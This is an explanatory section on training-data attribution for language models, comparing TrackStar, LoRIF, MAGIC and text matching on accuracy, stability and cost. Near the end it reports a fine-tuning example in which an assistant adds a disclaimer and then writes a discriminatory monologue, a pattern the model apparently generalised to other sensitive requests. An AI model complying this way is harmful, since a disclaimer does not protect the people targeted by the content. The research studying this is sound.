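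Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) applied the approach to a full training set in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, using a method called TrackStar. They scored all 365 million passages that an 8-billion-parameter model was trained on, storing 65,536 numbers for each. TrackStar also scales every gradient to the same length, because otherwise long, irrelevant passages with large gradients tend to rank highest.

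### How well the estimates match retraining

Large models do not reach the lowest possible loss, and a gradient from the end of training may be a poor guide to a document's effect near the beginning. Only retraining can show how much this affects the estimates, so researchers test them by retraining small models.

Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, measured the effect of removing single examples from a set of 1,024 used to train GPT2-small, a model with 124 million parameters. They tested 50 removals with 50 random seeds each, because chance in training makes two runs on the same data give different models. This takes 2,500 runs, plus 50 with nothing removed. The rank correlation between LoRIF's estimates and the measured effects averaged 0.40, compared with 0.36 for an earlier method, LoGRA. A correlation of this size is useful for narrowing a search, but a document ranked near the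 top may still have had little effect.

Removing random subsets of training examples and predicting the results gave similar scores. This test uses the LDS described earlier, with training examples in place of passages. EK-FAC, the method in the 2023 study, scored 0.39 on a larger set, and the best version of LoRIF scored 0.34. A simple product of gradients, without the Hessian, scored only 0.06.

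Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, tried to avoid relying on the final weights. They used MAGIC, which works backwards through every update in training, on models with 86 and 152 million parameters that learned arithmetic. Over the full training run of the smaller model, the numbers in this calculation grew so large that 44.7% of the scores were unusable. Limiting their size fixed this, but the LDS was only 0.17 to 0.22, which was not distinguishable from chance with 12 subsets per run.

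The method worked well over short stretches of the larger model's training, with an LDS between 0.86 and 0.99 for four 100-step windows. A score from one of these windows measures only the effect of a block of text during those 100 steps, given what the model had already learned, and leaves out most of the training data.

Even accurate scores applied only to the training run that produced them. When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, the batch size or the training algorithm, the new rankings of the same blocks were almost unrelated to the old ones, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.09. If this also holds for large models, the page most responsible for a behaviour may differ from one training run to the next, even when all the runs produce the same behaviour.

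Results for whole kinds of text were more stable. Lee and colleagues retrained the larger model from a checkpoint where it could solve only a few of 200 test problems. Without the worked examples in its training data, it solved none. It solved 148 after random removals of the same size and 126 without the simple arithmetic facts. The worked examples had the same format as the test, so part of their effect may come from practice with that format.

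Duplicates make attribution harder in training data, as they do in prompts. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), which varied one property of the training text at a time, reports that repeated facts and distracting documents both lower the performance of attribution methods. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared methods on choosing training data, filtering out toxic text and tracing facts. No method was best at all three, and simpler baselines were sometimes competitive.

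### Documents that state a fact and documents that influence it

Chang and colleagues asked whether the passages that most affect a factual answer are also the ones that state the fact. For each of 5,415 facts, they compared TrackStar's top ten passages with the top ten from two ordinary search methods, BM25 and Gecko. BM25 ranks passages by the words they share with the query, and Gecko ranks them by similarity of meaning.

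They measured a passage's influence by training the finished model on it for one more step and recording how much more likely the correct answer became.

| Passages chosen by | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| Gecko | 82.6% | 0.54% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11% |

Word search was much better at finding supporting passages, but TrackStar's passages affected the model about two and a half times as much as word search's did. In a separate test on sentences from Wikipedia, training on a sentence known to state the fact raised the answer's probability by 0.52%, while training on TrackStar's selections raised it by 0.90%.

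Many of the influential passages contained only part of the fact. For the answer that the Munich Symphony Orchestra comes from Germany, the top passage was a listing for a recording by the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. For the question of which city Alemayehu Shumye died in, the top passage was a biography of a professor with the same first name. Such passages may strengthen general associations, such as those between a name and a country, that the model uses when it hasn't learned the particular fact. Other influential passages were noise, such as a podcast announcement for the question of where Cadillac was founded.

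The extra training step is a doubtful substitute for removal, however, because it measures what training on a passage once more would add now. If the model has already learned a fact well, another passage stating it adds little, even if the model needed the earlier ones to learn it. The test also favours methods like TrackStar, which select passages whose gradients point the same way as the answer's, because a training step moves the weights along the passage's gradient. The gap between stating a fact and influencing the model's answer is probably real, but it might be smaller if measured by retraining. Chang and colleagues found that the gap narrowed as models grew and trained for longer.

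Li and colleagues found a similar mismatch between relevance and effect on the response in the fine-tuning data of OLMo-3-7B. A method that retrieves examples with similar internal representations scored 2.83 out of 5 for relevance, above LoGRA's 2.49. But one training step on the examples it retrieved raised the probability of the response by 0.14%, compared with 0.55% for LoGRA's. LoRIF did best on both measures.

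Li and colleagues also describe a training example that similarity search missed, in which a user asks for a discriminatory monologue set in a fictional future and the assistant adds a disclaimer and complies. Both gradient methods ranked this example first for many requests on other sensitive subjects, such as verbal abuse and legal negligence. They suggest that the model had learned to add a disclaimer and then comply. A developer who wanted to change that behavior would learn little from searching for documents on the same topics.

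### Matching the text

OLMoTrace, a tool from 2025, searches a model's training data for stretches of text that appear word for word in the model's answer. The search is quick, and it returns real documents, so the references cannot be made up. A long and unusual match is good evidence that the model was trained on that text or a copy of it.

Finding an answer's wording in a training document doesn't show that the answer depends on that document, because many other pages may contain the same words. A search for matching words can also miss influential documents that share little wording with the answer, as in the disclaimer example. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) treats influence, not shared wording, as the aim of attribution. It tested its method by removing 20 to 100 top-ranked training samples and retraining from scratch, but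 for only four test samples.

### Costs in orders of magnitude

The table gives rough estimates of the computation needed for a model like the one Chang and colleagues used, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained with two passes over 160 billion tokens. The unit is the computation needed to generate one 300-token answer. The figures are calculated on the assumption that training on a token takes three times as much computation as reading it.

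| Method | Work done once | Work for each answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model names a document | Additional training | Less than 1 |
| Text matching | Building a text index | A text search |
| Influence estimates from a stored index | 10⁹ | 10 |
| Retraining without one document | 10⁹ | 1 |
| Retraining without each of 365 million documents in turn | 10¹⁸ | 10⁸ |

Building a gradient index takes about as much computation as retraining once, but the index gives an estimate for every document, while the retrained model gives a result for only one. The index also needs a lot of storage, 87 terabytes in this case.

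LoRIF reduces storage by keeping a compressed version of each gradient. For OLMo-3-7B's fine-tuning data, it needed 81 gibibytes, compared with LoGRA's 1,639, and scored 1,000 answers in 36 seconds instead of 13 minutes. Its results were slightly weaker. EK-FAC recomputes the gradients for each batch of questions. On GPT2-small, it took 20 hours to process 487 questions, while the most accurate version of LoRIF took about five minutes.

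Training a model to name its documents requires nearly all the computation up front. Huang and colleagues calculate that a system that retrieves documents for every question processes about 130 times as many input tokens as their model, which answers and cites without retrieving documents. Retraining without a source remains practical mainly for small models and small fine-tuning sets. Li and colleagues, for example, used a set of 1,024 examples for their 2,550 training runs.
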